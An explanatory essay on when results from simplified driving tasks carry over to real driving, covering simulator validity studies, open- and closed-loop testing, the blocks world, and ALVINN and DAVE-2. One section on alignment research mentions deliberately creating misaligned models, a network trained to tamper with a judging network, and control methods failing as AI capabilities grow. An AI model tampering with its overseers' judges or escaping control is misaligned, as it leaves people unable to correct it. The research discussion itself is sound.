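# Simplified driving tasks as test beds for AI: when their results carry over to real driving and when they mislead

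## What a simplified driving task leaves out, and what a result on it can show

A simplified driving task is a version of driving in which researchers remove some variables or hold them fixed so that they can study the rest. It might use a single empty lane, a simulated town, a collection of recorded drives, or a map that shows every car as a rectangle. Researchers use these tasks because testing an unfinished system on real roads is slow, expensive and dangerous, and because they can't reproduce the same traffic exactly. AI researchers have long started with simplified problems, and an earlier generation studied reasoning using toy blocks on a tabletop.

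People usually want to draw conclusions about the target task, which here means driving a car with passengers through ordinary traffic. An omitted variable is anything that affects the outcome of the target task but is absent from the simplified task or held fixed in it. Every simplified task omits a great deal, but most omissions do not undermine most conclusions. For example, leaving birds out of the simulated sky does not weaken a lane-keeping experiment. Whether an omission matters depends on how driving works and on exactly what someone claims from the result.

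### What there is to leave out

Engineers have traditionally built automated driving from separate subsystems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists these as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns camera images and radar or lidar (laser scanner) readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead or a red light. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the ego vehicle, the car the system is driving. Control operates the steering, throttle and brake to follow the path. Many newer systems train the whole chain together, an approach called end-to-end driving. Many of the influential ones still have recognisable stages inside, and the old division is still a good way to describe a test. For example, a researcher who gives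 a planner the exact position of every car has removed perception from the task, however the planner works internally.

Psychologists divide human driving into levels by how far ahead the driver has to think. Blana (1996), in *Driving simulator validation studies*, describes three. At the strategic level, the driver chooses a route and may plan the whole trip. The tactical level covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, turning and judging a gap, over seconds to a few minutes. At the control level, the driver holds speed and lane position over a few seconds or less, almost without noticing. A lane-following task includes only the control level. Blana adds that behaviour at this level is the easiest to compare between a simulator and a road, because interactions with other road users complicate the two higher levels. The evidence that results from simplified tasks carry over to real driving is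 therefore likely to be best for control, the most mechanical part of driving.

The main things that a researcher can remove are these:

| What goes | How it goes | What the test can no longer reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The simulator supplies exact positions of cars, lanes and lights | Objects that the system misses or misreads |
| Other road users | The road is empty, or the other cars replay a recording | Trouble with yielding, merging and being cut off |
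| Feedback from one's own actions | The system proposes a path that nobody drives | Whether it recovers from its own mistakes |
| Time | The test lasts seconds, or the simulation waits for the computer | Slow drift over a long drive; decisions that arrive too late |
| Rare events | The routes contain only ordinary driving | Behaviour at a junction where the traffic lights have failed |
| Human purposes | Nobody in the car is going anywhere or can get hurt | Whether the driving suits the trip; the effects of haste and fear |

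These omissions overlap. A simulator that supplies exact positions removes the need for sensors, and with them the rare events that disrupt sensing, such as low sun in the camera. *Miniature Autonomy as Means to Find New Approaches in Reliable Autonomous Driving* (Tiedemann, Schwalb and colleagues, 2022) cites faults of this sort that simulation missed and test drives later exposed. The causes included particular lighting conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles.

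The purposes listed in the table matter for both machines and people. The same camera image can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the passenger wants to go. A network that only copies steering from images cannot determine which is needed, so researchers added the navigation command as an input. The lack of a purpose is less visible when a person drives a simulator. Blana describes the concern that people in a simulator feel neither time pressure nor risk, so their speed and accuracy may differ a good deal from those on a road.

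### Two ways to test a policy

A policy is the rule that turns a car's observations into an action or a planned path, and it is now usually a neural network. Researchers obtain policies mainly in two ways. In imitation learning, they collect examples of what a human driver or an expert program did and adjust the network until its output resembles the examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score over time. The reward function might give one point per metre of progress and subtract a thousand for a collision. Imitation learning can work from recordings alone, but reinforcement learning generally needs surroundings that respond to the policy's actions, which for driving nearly always means a simulator. Guan and colleagues describe imitation as the dominant method of the two.

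In an open-loop test, the policy receives a moment from a recording of a real drive and proposes a path for the next few seconds. The tester measures how far this path lies from the one the human driver took, usually by the average displacement error, which is the distance between the planned and recorded positions averaged over the time steps. The next moment comes from the recording regardless of what the policy proposed. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, in simulation or on a road, and its actions affect what it encounters next.

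Human driving is a closed-loop activity. A driver steers, watches what the car does and steers again. Blana, drawing on the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, contrasts this with throwing a baseball, where the pitcher can correct nothing after releasing the ball. An open-loop test treats driving as a long series of separate throws, and its results can differ from those of a closed-loop test for several reasons.

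As I read the field's surveys, the most important omission is built into the open-loop test, which puts the policy only in situations that the human driver got into. A closed-loop test puts the policy in the situations that its own driving leads to.

Testing a policy against recorded driving doesn't show how it handles the positions it reaches through compounding error, when small mistakes carry it into places it never trained on and it makes larger ones there. Guan and colleagues give further reasons why scores on recordings can mislead. A good alternative to the recorded path can get a poor displacement score. If the recorded driver swung out past a parked van, a policy that waits behind the van scores badly, though waiting may be just as safe. Nothing in a recording reacts to the policy either, and the score usually ignores broken traffic rules. Closed-loop results are imperfect too, because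 they also depend on the simulator's physics, chance, and the controller that turns the planned path into steering.

### Existence, ranking and rate claims

People use results on simplified tasks to support claims of quite different strength.

An existence claim holds that something can be done at all, for example that a network can steer a car from camera images. One genuine success proves it. But success on a simplified task proves only that the simplified task is possible, and someone has to repeat it on the full task before the claim applies there. If the simplified task is easier in every respect, however, a system that fails it will also fail the full task. That condition is hard to meet, because a simplification can also remove something that helps.

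To show that one system ranks above another, researchers need to test both under the same conditions, with enough runs that luck does not explain the difference. They also need some reason to think that the omitted variables would not hurt one system much more than the other. For example, if failed traffic lights add the same amount to every system's failure rate, leaving them out does not change the ranking.

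Researchers often check whether a cheap test ranks systems properly by computing a correlation between its scores and those of a more demanding test. The ordinary correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and is close to 1 when the pairs of scores lie near a rising straight line. It takes no notice of a constant gap: if every car in a simulator goes exactly 10 km/h slower than on the road, the correlation is a perfect 1. Rank correlation replaces each score by its place in the order. With n systems and no ties, Spearman's version is

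ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a system's two places. Suppose five planners finish in the same order in both tests except that the top two change places. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, which looks excellent, yet the cheap test has picked the wrong winner. Had the bottom two changed places, ρ would also be 0.9. Guan and colleagues describe a real case of this kind: open-loop scores that take safety into account can track closed-loop driving scores better than displacement errors do, but some systems still change places.

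A rate claim is about how often something happens, such as one crash per million miles. The number itself has to carry over to real driving, so the test must contain hazards in the same proportions as the road, or the analyst must correct for the difference. Supporting a rate claim also takes a lot of driving. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Showing that a planner fails at fewer than 0.2% of junctions therefore takes about 1,500 junctions without a failure, and showing fewer than one crash per million miles takes about three million miles without a crash. More simulated miles do not help if the simulator leaves out whatever causes the crashes.

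Road testing has weaknesses too. Guan and colleagues note that it shows how a system behaves in operation, but gives outsiders little they can reproduce and makes controlled comparisons difficult. A simplified task may well be better for finding out why one design outperforms another.

### Absolute and relative validity

Road-safety researchers were testing people in driving simulators long before there were learned policies to rank, and they too needed to know whether their results held on roads. Blana gives the two standards they settled on. A simulator has relative validity when the differences between conditions have the same order and direction as on the road. It has absolute validity when the numbers are also about equal. A claim about ranking needs relative validity, while a claim about a rate needs absolute validity or a known correction.

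Fildes, Godley and colleagues (1997), in *Perceptual countermeasures simulator validation study*, tested raised strips that an Australian council had laid across suburban roads to slow drivers before junctions and curves. Twenty-four people drove an instrumented car along a route with treated and untreated sites, and another 24 drove matching sites in a simulator. The strips slowed drivers by an average of 2% on the road and 8% in the simulator. A road authority relying on the simulator would have correctly concluded that the strips work, but would have expected four times the effect measured on the road.

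Agreement between the simulator and the road also varied with the measure and the place. Speed matched well at stop signs and on curves but not at the roundabout, which was unconvincing in the simulator and made participants uncomfortable. Deceleration at stop signs showed the opposite pattern from the one on the road. But the simulator allowed an experiment that would have been awkward on a street. The researchers switched off the strips' rumble but left the lines visible, and tested a third group of 24. These drivers still slowed down, but markedly less than those who had the rumble.

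In a related comparison of mean speed, Triggs, Godley and Fildes (2002) had 24 people drive a car and 20 drive the simulator. Rumble strips changed the pattern of slowing in very similar ways, which established relative validity, but people generally drove faster in the real car, so the simulator lacked absolute validity. In *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*, Blaauw (1982) found that speed control on a straight road had good absolute and relative validity. Lane position had only relative validity, because the simulator's cabin did not move and drivers could not feel the car moving sideways. Leaving out this motion made the simplified task harder. His simulator also separated experienced from inexperienced drivers more sharply than the real car did, which makes a difference easier to detect but exaggerates its size.

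Simulators cannot always be trusted to show even the direction of an effect. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 direct comparisons with on-road driving. The simulator reached absolute or relative validity in about half of them, and its results were not valid in a third. The review also found no straightforward relationship between how realistic a simulator is and how valid its results are. Even the favourable findings deserve some suspicion. Blana complains that several researchers claimed absolute validity without stating how close the numbers had to be, and a comparison with few drivers can easily miss a difference that matters in practice.

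*Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* compared how thirty experienced drivers performed in a road test with an expert assessor and in two simulators. The simulators largely agreed with each other, even numerically, but drivers' performance in them correlated little with their performance on the road. A simulator can thus reproduce how a harder scenario affects drivers in general and still be poor at showing which driver is better. This should worry anyone who uses a benchmark to rank driving policies, since a ranking is meant to show which policy is better. Agreement between two benchmarks is weak evidence that either predicts real driving if both leave out the same features of it.

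### Weighing a result for the target

When the simplified task and the target differ in known ways, it is sometimes possible to correct for the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when. Their opening example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If the trial gives the effect of the treatment at each age, and that effect is the same in both cities, one can take the Los Angeles result for each age and weight it by New York's ages. In their notation, with an asterisk for the target,

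P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z).

For driving, x is the system at the wheel, y is the outcome and z is a condition such as the state of the traffic lights:

P_target(outcome | system) = Σ_z P(outcome | system, z) × P_target(z).

For each condition, the formula multiplies how often the system produces the outcome in the test by how common the condition is in the target, then adds up the products. The "do" means that the experimenter sets x instead of just observing it. If owners switch a driving system on only in good weather, the crash record of cars with the system on combines the effects of the system and the weather.

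The formula depends on assumptions, each of which can fail in driving. The main one is that results within each condition are the same in both settings, so that a planner fails at dark junctions exactly as often in the simulator as on the road. This assumption is false if simulated darkness looks different to a camera from real darkness.

The condition must also be what affects the result, or at least be related to what does in the same way in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which has no effect on the treatment but is correlated with age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier in life, people with equal skill in the two cities differ in age and respond differently, so weighting by skill gives a wrong answer. Weighting by the number of vehicles at a junction could fail in the same way if a planner handles cyclists badly and one town has more cyclists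 for the same amount of traffic.

Finally, the system must not change how often the condition occurs. Pearl and Bareinboim's counterexample is a biological marker through which the treatment affects the disease. This problem is common in driving. A hesitant planner may collect a queue of cars behind it, so the share of junctions with a car close behind depends on which planner is driving. The weights must then be the shares that occur when that planner drives in the target, and the most direct way to learn them is to let it drive there.

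Pearl and Bareinboim use a causal diagram in which an extra arrow marks each mechanism that may differ between the two settings. Leaving out an arrow assumes that the mechanism is the same in both, and somebody should be ready to defend that assumption. If every mechanism has an extra arrow, the study contributes nothing to the answer.

The weighting can affect the result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two planners cross junctions where the traffic lights either work or are out, and the lights are out at 1% of real junctions.

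| | Fails, lights working | Fails, lights dark | Fails overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 0.1% | 10% | 0.199% |
| Planner B | 0.15% | 1% | 0.1585% |

A fails at 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199% of junctions, and B fails at 0.99 × 0.15% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.1585%. In a test where all the lights work, A fails a third less often than B. On real roads B is better, because half of A's failures come from the 1% of junctions that the test left out. B is better whenever dark junctions make up more than about 0.55% of the total.

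The formula gives this answer only because the table has a column for dark lights. A test with no dark junctions leaves that column empty, and reweighting the results from working lights cannot fill it. If the tester knows that 1% of real junctions are dark but not how often the planners fail there, A's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.099% to 1.099%, and B's anywhere from 0.1485% to 1.1485%. Those ranges overlap almost completely, and testing a million more junctions with working lights would not narrow them.

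Telling the two planners apart by ordinary driving would take about 170,000 junctions each, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates with working lights are already known, about 500 junctions each where the traffic lights are out would be enough. But someone first has to think of testing with the lights out. Tiedemann and colleagues note that some faults behind accidents of automated vehicles are easy to identify and fix afterwards, but that if developers do not know of the condition that causes a fault, their simulation may not contain it.

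## The argument for starting small: the blocks world and its critics

AI researchers argued about what a small test can miss long before learned policies drove cars. Around 1970, much of the argument concerned the blocks world, a table top, usually simulated, on which a program moves coloured blocks and pyramids. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, defended working on such problems and tried to explain how the results would eventually apply to larger ones.

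### Micro-worlds

In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) wrote that programs did well by human standards on puzzles and games that had little to do with the rest of life. On problems that required some grasp of space, time or what people want, the programs "hardly approach the competence of a small child". To remedy this, Minsky and Papert proposed building a collection of better small problems. They called each simplified model a micro-world, and they accepted that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world.

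Their justification came from physics. An engineer studying a vibrating system first assumes that its parts are rigid and that there is no friction. The equations then give infinite resistance to disturbance at one frequency, which is absurd. The engineer infers that the real system has a resonance near that frequency, adds damping to the model, and solves the new equations around it.

A weight on a spring is a simpler case. If someone pushes it back and forth with force F at frequency ω, and there is no friction, the size of its swing is

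A = F / |k − mω²|,

where k is the stiffness of the spring and m is the mass. The swing is infinite when ω² = k/m. Friction of strength c changes the formula to

A = F / √((k − mω²)² + c²ω²),

which stays finite. If the friction is small, the largest swing still comes at almost the same frequency. The frictionless model therefore gets the frequency nearly right and the size hopelessly wrong, and an engineer who knows this can use the one and ignore the other.

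In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) planned to treat common sense in the same way. They would build several micro-worlds, each with a small but complete problem-solving program, and learn how to "knit them together". The simple solutions would serve as rough plans for more sophisticated programs. They also wanted to start small because they thought a young science learns more from understanding a few problems thoroughly than from speculating about intelligence in general.

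The comparison with physics is only partly convincing. The engineer has equations for the system with friction and knows at which frequencies the simple model is unreliable. Nobody had anything similar for everyday life, so nobody could tell which conclusions from a micro-world would hold there. Minsky and Papert said that a central problem in AI was how to use such models without being misled by them.

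### How SHRDLU understood a sentence

The best-known program for the blocks world was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote as a doctoral student at MIT. Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* describes a system that answers questions, carries out commands and accepts new information in ordinary English. A person typed sentences, and a simulated arm moved blocks on a screen.

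Winograd's *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974) reprints a long dialogue between a person and SHRDLU, with his comments. In one exchange, the person types "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". Grammatically, this could mean either that the pyramid is standing on a block and should go into the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. SHRDLU checked both readings against the scene, found that only the second made sense, moved the pyramid and answered "OK".

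The program first used a grammar to divide the sentence into units. The definitions of the words, which were themselves small programs, then turned the units into a procedure. The procedure ran against a list of facts, for example that B1 is a block, that B1 is red and that B1 supports B2. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid", the procedure picked a block, checked that it was red and that its sides were equal, and looked for a pyramid on top. If a check failed, it went back and tried another block.

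The program handled commands in a similar way. Before grasping a block, it checked whether the arm was holding something else and, if so, set a goal of getting rid of that object. It kept a record of these goals, so it could answer "why did you do that?" by naming the goal that the action directly served.

All this depended on the domain. There were so few objects that the program could try them one by one. Its facts about them were also complete. When the person claimed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, SHRDLU replied that there had been only four and listed them. A program with a partial list could not have contradicted the person, because the fifth block might have been missing from its records. SHRDLU also didn't need a camera, since Winograd supplied the scene as a list of statements.

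Only the arm touched the blocks, so a fact stayed true until the arm changed it. Nobody had a reason to lie. The program knew every property of the blocks at the start except who owned them, and it accepted whatever the person told it.

A children's story that Minsky and Papert discuss shows how much harder the problem becomes when it involves other people. Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. A program that accepts every statement as true will conclude that the ball is poor. If it records only that Janet thinks the ball is poor, it is still wrong, because she is saying so to get a better trade. To follow the story, the program needs a model of bargaining. Its model of Bill also needs to include a simpler version of that model, because he may or may not fall for the trick. A driver faces the same kind of problem when judging whether another driver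 edging out of a side road is bluffing.

### Attempts to go further

Eugene Charniak, a graduate student at MIT, took on children's stories as the next step. Minsky and Papert listed what a program would need to know to understand even a small part of a story about Janet, including ownership, presents, stealing, moods and the relative value of food and toys. They insisted that the full list was large but finite, and guessed that fewer than a million statements would be enough to orient a powerful intelligence to the real world. A year later they wrote that the common sense involved in getting to the airport or changing a tyre could fill a small book, and that each new problem area needed a new catalogue of knowledge.

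The laboratory also wanted a vision system that could make sense of a desk littered with books, pens and telephones, but its programs worked well only on very simple objects, lit to avoid most shadows and reflections. Minsky and Papert's (1973) *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* still listed a joint demonstration of language, vision and action among its future milestones.

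By 1974 most researchers had stopped building whole systems like SHRDLU. Winograd described the work of the time as fragmented, with people studying separate components that they hoped to combine later. He said he would now do many things in SHRDLU very differently. He also warned that a program may succeed because its author chose a problem that a simple special-purpose trick can solve. His examples were two earlier programs, one that solved algebra problems and one that imitated a psychiatrist by matching patterns in what people typed.

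Winograd later judged SHRDLU itself more harshly. In a 1991 oral-history interview, he recalled working through the famous dialogue line by line, which today would be called tuning the program on its own test set. He said the program would probably have answered a question similar to one in the dialogue, but nobody had tried to make it good enough to hand to someone else. The pressure was to produce a demonstration, and he compared the results of such pressure to Potemkin villages.

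### Lighthill, Dreyfus and Brooks

Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI and published it with replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine the items in a program's store of knowledge grows far faster than the store itself.

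Blocks themselves show how quickly this happens. The number of ways to arrange n different blocks in stacks on a table is

Σ_{k=1}^{n} C(n−1, k−1) × n!/k!,

where k is the number of stacks and C(n−1, k−1) counts the ways to cut a line of n blocks into k pieces. Three blocks have 13 arrangements, ten have about 59 million, and twenty have about 3 × 10²⁰. No program could search through the last of these one by one.

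A programmer can avoid most of the search by telling the program to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom. This never takes more than two moves per block, but it often takes more moves than necessary, and finding the shortest plan remains hard. The shortcut comes from the programmer's knowledge of blocks and doesn't help with other problems, such as translating Russian. This illustrates Lighthill's other main point, that the programs he reviewed did well when, and only when, people had built in a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem.

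He admired Winograd's thesis and thought it would influence the psychology of language. But he noted that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about the table top, and that the program could resolve ambiguous sentences by logical proof only because the material was so restricted. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the program to a much wider subject.

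Lighthill was largely right about extending those methods but too pessimistic about the tasks. He wrote that recognizing handwriting appeared completely out of reach, and that chess masters easily beat the best programs. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and programs now read handwriting and converse about almost any subject. Modern language programs learned from enormous collections of text, an approach that drew little on the idea of joining up micro-worlds.

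Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, objected to the idea of joining small worlds like the blocks world. A physicist can study a pendulum separately because the same laws apply to it inside and outside the laboratory, but Dreyfus denied that everyday understanding divides up like this. Bargaining, for example, makes sense only to someone who already understands wanting, owning and being cheated, and each of these leads on to others. A model has to include them all to be a model of bargaining, so it can't be small. Dreyfus would have predicted Charniak's growing catalogue, although a task that was merely very large would also have produced one after a few years' work.

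Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that researchers using small worlds had done the hard part themselves. His example in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) is a hungry person in a room with a chair and bananas hanging out of reach. Researchers gave their planning programs symbols for the person, the chair and the bananas rather than a photograph of the scene, so they had already decided what in the room mattered. Brooks thought that making this decision was most of intelligence. The same criticism applies to Winograd's list of facts about the blocks and to any driving test that gives the planner the exact positions of nearby cars.

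Brooks also had a practical worry that an engineer working in a room with matt walls and coloured blocks could easily build a component that relied on those features without realising it. The rest of the robot might then come to rely on that component. He therefore insisted on testing robots in ordinary surroundings. He still started small, but he simplified the task instead of the surroundings, giving his robots very modest jobs such as wandering about without hitting things.

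### What small experiments are good for

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist who replied to Lighthill in the same report, argued that basic AI research had its own aim: to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour and to describe them precisely. A small domain helps with this because a researcher can change one thing and hold everything else fixed, as the road-safety researchers did when they varied the rumble of their simulated strips. Others can also repeat the experiment exactly. In 2023, half a century after Winograd's thesis, a programmer reproduced the whole SHRDLU dialogue with a new system.

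Small domains also make faults easy to find. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in his doctoral research at MIT. Block C starts on block A, with block B beside them on the table. The goal is a stack with A on B and B on C. Many planners of the early 1970s split such a goal into parts, here "A on B" and "B on C", and completed one part before starting the other.

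If the planner begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to put B on C, but A is on top of B, so it must take A off again. If it begins with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A, and must then take the pile apart to free A. The right plan mixes the two parts by moving C to the table, putting B on C, and then putting A on B.

With three blocks, anyone can check by hand that neither order of the two parts works, and that the fault lies in finishing one part before starting the other. In a factory or a city, the same fault would be hidden among many others, but it would still be there, since a larger problem can easily contain this one. In this case, failure on the small task is better evidence about large tasks than success would have been.

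### Weak systems and strong ones

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They now disagree, on similar grounds, about whether small experiments on weak systems reveal how to control much stronger ones.

*Is there a benefit in low capability AI Alignment research?*, a post on an alignment forum, argues for studying alignment in weak systems. It treats every unwanted action as a mismatch between the intended goal and the learned one, and suggests that this problem is about equally complex at any level of ability. If so, researchers should study it where experiments are cheap. The post proposes training one network on a task, a second to judge whether the first is behaving as intended, and a third to tamper with the setup so that the second judges wrongly. In a better-known proposal, *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues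 call for researchers to create misaligned models deliberately and test fixes on them, much as biologists breed laboratory animals with a disease to test treatments.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the best-known author on the other side, and the forum post was partly a response to him. He argued in 2022 that an AI system's abilities may at some point begin to extend to many new kinds of problem, while the methods that kept it under control do not. On this view, a treatment could pass every test on weak systems and then fail, because the tests did not include that change in abilities.

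Neither side can settle this with weak systems alone. An experiment on a small model can prove that a kind of failure occurs or that a proposed treatment fails to remove it, but not that a successful treatment will keep working in a system with abilities that no tested model has. Researchers can narrow the gap by repeating the experiment on increasingly capable models, but if Soares is right about a sudden change, they may not be able to predict it from the trend.

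### Which claims the blocks world supported

Work in the blocks world could show that something was possible for a program. SHRDLU proved that a program could combine grammar, meaning and knowledge of a scene well enough to follow a conversation if someone had given it every relevant fact. It took other programs, built differently, to prove that this was also possible for subjects where nobody can supply all the facts.

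The blocks world was a poor guide to which AI methods would work best elsewhere. Minsky and Papert favoured programs with carefully organised knowledge of their subject over programs that relied on more powerful general methods. They were right about the blocks world, but for language as a whole, general learning methods with a great deal of computing power have since done much better than hand-built programs. The learned systems also contain a great deal of knowledge, so Minsky and Papert were not wrong about its importance. But because one student could type in everything there was to know about the blocks, the blocks world gave little idea of how badly entering knowledge by hand would work elsewhere.

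Winograd had prepared the SHRDLU dialogue line by line, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the program would have misunderstood a stranger.

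## Following a lane: from ALVINN to miniature cars

Lane following is about the simplest driving task. The car has to stay between two edges, with no route to choose, no junctions and often no traffic. It involves only what Blana calls the control level, where results should carry over to the road most easily. Researchers have tested neural networks on lane following since the late 1980s, first with a van, later with ordinary cars and with miniature cars small enough to drive around a room.

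### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon University to steer the Navlab, a Chevy van carrying computers, a video camera and a laser range finder. Pomerleau (1989) described a network with three layers of units, each of which holds a number. Of the 1,217 units in the first layer, 960 held a 30 by 32 grid of brightness values from the camera, 256 held an 8 by 32 grid of distances from the range finder, and one recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These units fed 29 hidden units in the middle layer, which fed 46 output units. One output unit gave the brightness of the road, and the other 45 stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van took the direction whose unit had the highest value.

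Pomerleau trained the network by backpropagation, the standard algorithm that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it slightly. The target was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The unit for that curve had a target value of 1, and the units on each side had targets of 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10, decreasing with distance, so choosing a nearly correct curve produced a smaller error than choosing one far off.

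Photographing roads under every condition seemed impractical, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew them. It had nearly 200 settings, including the road's width and curvature, the shadows, and the van's distance from the centre. After 40 passes through 1,200 of these drawings, the network came within two units of the right direction on about 90% of new drawings. It could also drive several miles of simulated road without leaving it. On the real van, it followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus in autumn sunshine, at half a metre per second, which took about 13 minutes. This showed that a network trained only on drawings could steer a real vehicle.

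The path had no obstacles. When Pomerleau replaced the range finder's readings with an image of an empty scene, the van drove just as well. The test therefore could not show whether the network would use the range finder properly when something was in the way. Pomerleau expected the sensor to matter much more in off-road driving.

In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported that differences between drawn and real roads often led to poor driving. For example, if the drawn roads curved less than the test road, the network handled sharp bends badly. Drawing roads with several lanes would also have needed a far more complicated program.

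### Training on a good driver

Pomerleau solved this by training the network on images from the van's own camera while a person drove, with the person's steering as the target. But a good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the images never show the view from near the edge or the steering that would correct it, which makes a network trained only on such driving prone to compounding error. The simulated drawings did not have this gap, because the van's position was one of the program's settings.

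Long straight roads also caused trouble, because the network received hundreds of nearly identical images and lost what it had learned about bends.

Pomerleau dealt with the missing views by shifting each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres. He moved nearby parts of the image further than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and changed the steering target for each shifted image to one that would bring the van back. To counter repetition, he kept a store of 200 images. In each round, 15 new images replaced the ten on which the network already did best and another five chosen at random. The random replacements stopped the store from filling with images from moments when the driver had briefly steered the wrong way.

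Training took about five minutes of driving at 4 mph, or a third of a mile. By then ALVINN had only five hidden units and used only the camera. It could drive at 20 mph, the van's top speed, on parts of the road where it had not trained. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult junction.

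### How errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage missing recovery examples can do. Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step in which the car does something wrong costs 1. In the situations that an expert driver gets into, the policy makes a mistake with average probability ε. If the car returned to the expert's path immediately after each mistake, the expected cost of a drive would be about εT. But with compounding error, one mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. All that can be guaranteed is that

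extra cost ≤ εT².

A longer drive has more chances for a first mistake, so the probability of making one is at most εT. That mistake can spoil up to T steps, which adds the second factor of T. If first mistakes are equally likely at every step, they spoil half the drive on average, which halves the figure, but it still grows with the square of T.

With ε = 0.0001, a drive of 100 steps has εT = 0.01 and a bound of εT² = 1. Over 200 steps, εT doubles to 0.02, but the bound rises to 4. In the worst case, the policy loses 1% of the shorter drive and 2% of the longer one.

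In actual lane following, errors usually add up more slowly than this. If the car always gets back within k steps, imperfect imitation adds only about εTk steps of error on average. With k = 5, that is 0.1 steps in a drive of 200. Shifted images help because they keep k small. A short test can hide a policy's inability to recover, because two policies with the same ε look almost alike until one of them makes its first mistake.

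Ross and Bagnell proposed letting the learner take over from the expert gradually, and tried this on a kart-racing game and on Mario Bros. A simpler method, DAgger, followed a year later. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an engineer trains a policy on an expert's driving, lets the policy drive, and records the situations it gets into. The expert then labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The engineer adds these examples to the original data, trains the policy again, and repeats.

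DAgger also trains the policy on situations that its own mistakes lead to. The upper bound on cost then grows roughly in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover from any single wrong action at little extra cost. The ε in this bound is a different quantity, the error rate in situations that the policy itself gets into. Training has to make that rate low, which may be difficult.

With DAgger, a half-trained policy has to drive the car, and a person has to judge the right steering angle without feeling the car respond. Training on shifted images avoids both problems, but it only teaches recovery from the errors that an engineer thought to include.

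### DAVE-2

The chip company NVIDIA returned to Pomerleau's idea with much more data and computing power. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a nine-layer network called DAVE-2 on a selection from about 72 hours of driving. The data came mostly from central New Jersey and included driving in rain, snow and fog and at night. The network had about 250,000 parameters and turned the image from one camera into a steering command, expressed as one divided by the turning radius so that driving straight ahead is zero.

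During data collection, the car carried three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras supplied real views from off-centre positions. Software warped these images to imitate views from other positions and from a car pointing at an angle to the road. For each altered image, the target was the steering command that would return the car to the correct position and direction in two seconds.

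The team had learned from a small wheeled robot that training needed rotated images as well as shifted ones, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Trained only on images shifted sideways, the robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The engineers suspected that it could correct its position but not its heading. When they added rotated images, it stayed on the path.

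They tested DAVE-2 in a simulator before taking it on the road. The simulator played recorded video, but warped each frame to show roughly what the camera would have seen from wherever the network's steering had taken the car. This made it a closed-loop test of steering, though nothing else on the road reacted to the car. If the car got more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put it back. Bojarski and colleagues assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, and defined

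autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions / seconds driven) × 100%.

One intervention per minute gives a score of 90%, one every five minutes gives 98%, and one every 100 minutes gives 99.9%. Scores that all sound excellent can therefore reflect intervention rates that differ a hundredfold.

On the road, DAVE-2 steered for about 98% of a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. This figure was measured as a share of driving time rather than calculated with the formula, so it means one intervention every five minutes only if each lasted about six seconds. If the driver had held the wheel for 30 seconds each time, the interventions would have been 25 minutes apart.

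The 98% also excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another. Adaptive cruise control set the car's speed, and early versions of the system couldn't plan a route, so a person had to take over at junctions. The result supports the claim that a network can learn to steer along many kinds of road without anyone programming it to find lane markings. It doesn't include a crash rate or show whether the same approach could deal with a cyclist or a give-way sign.

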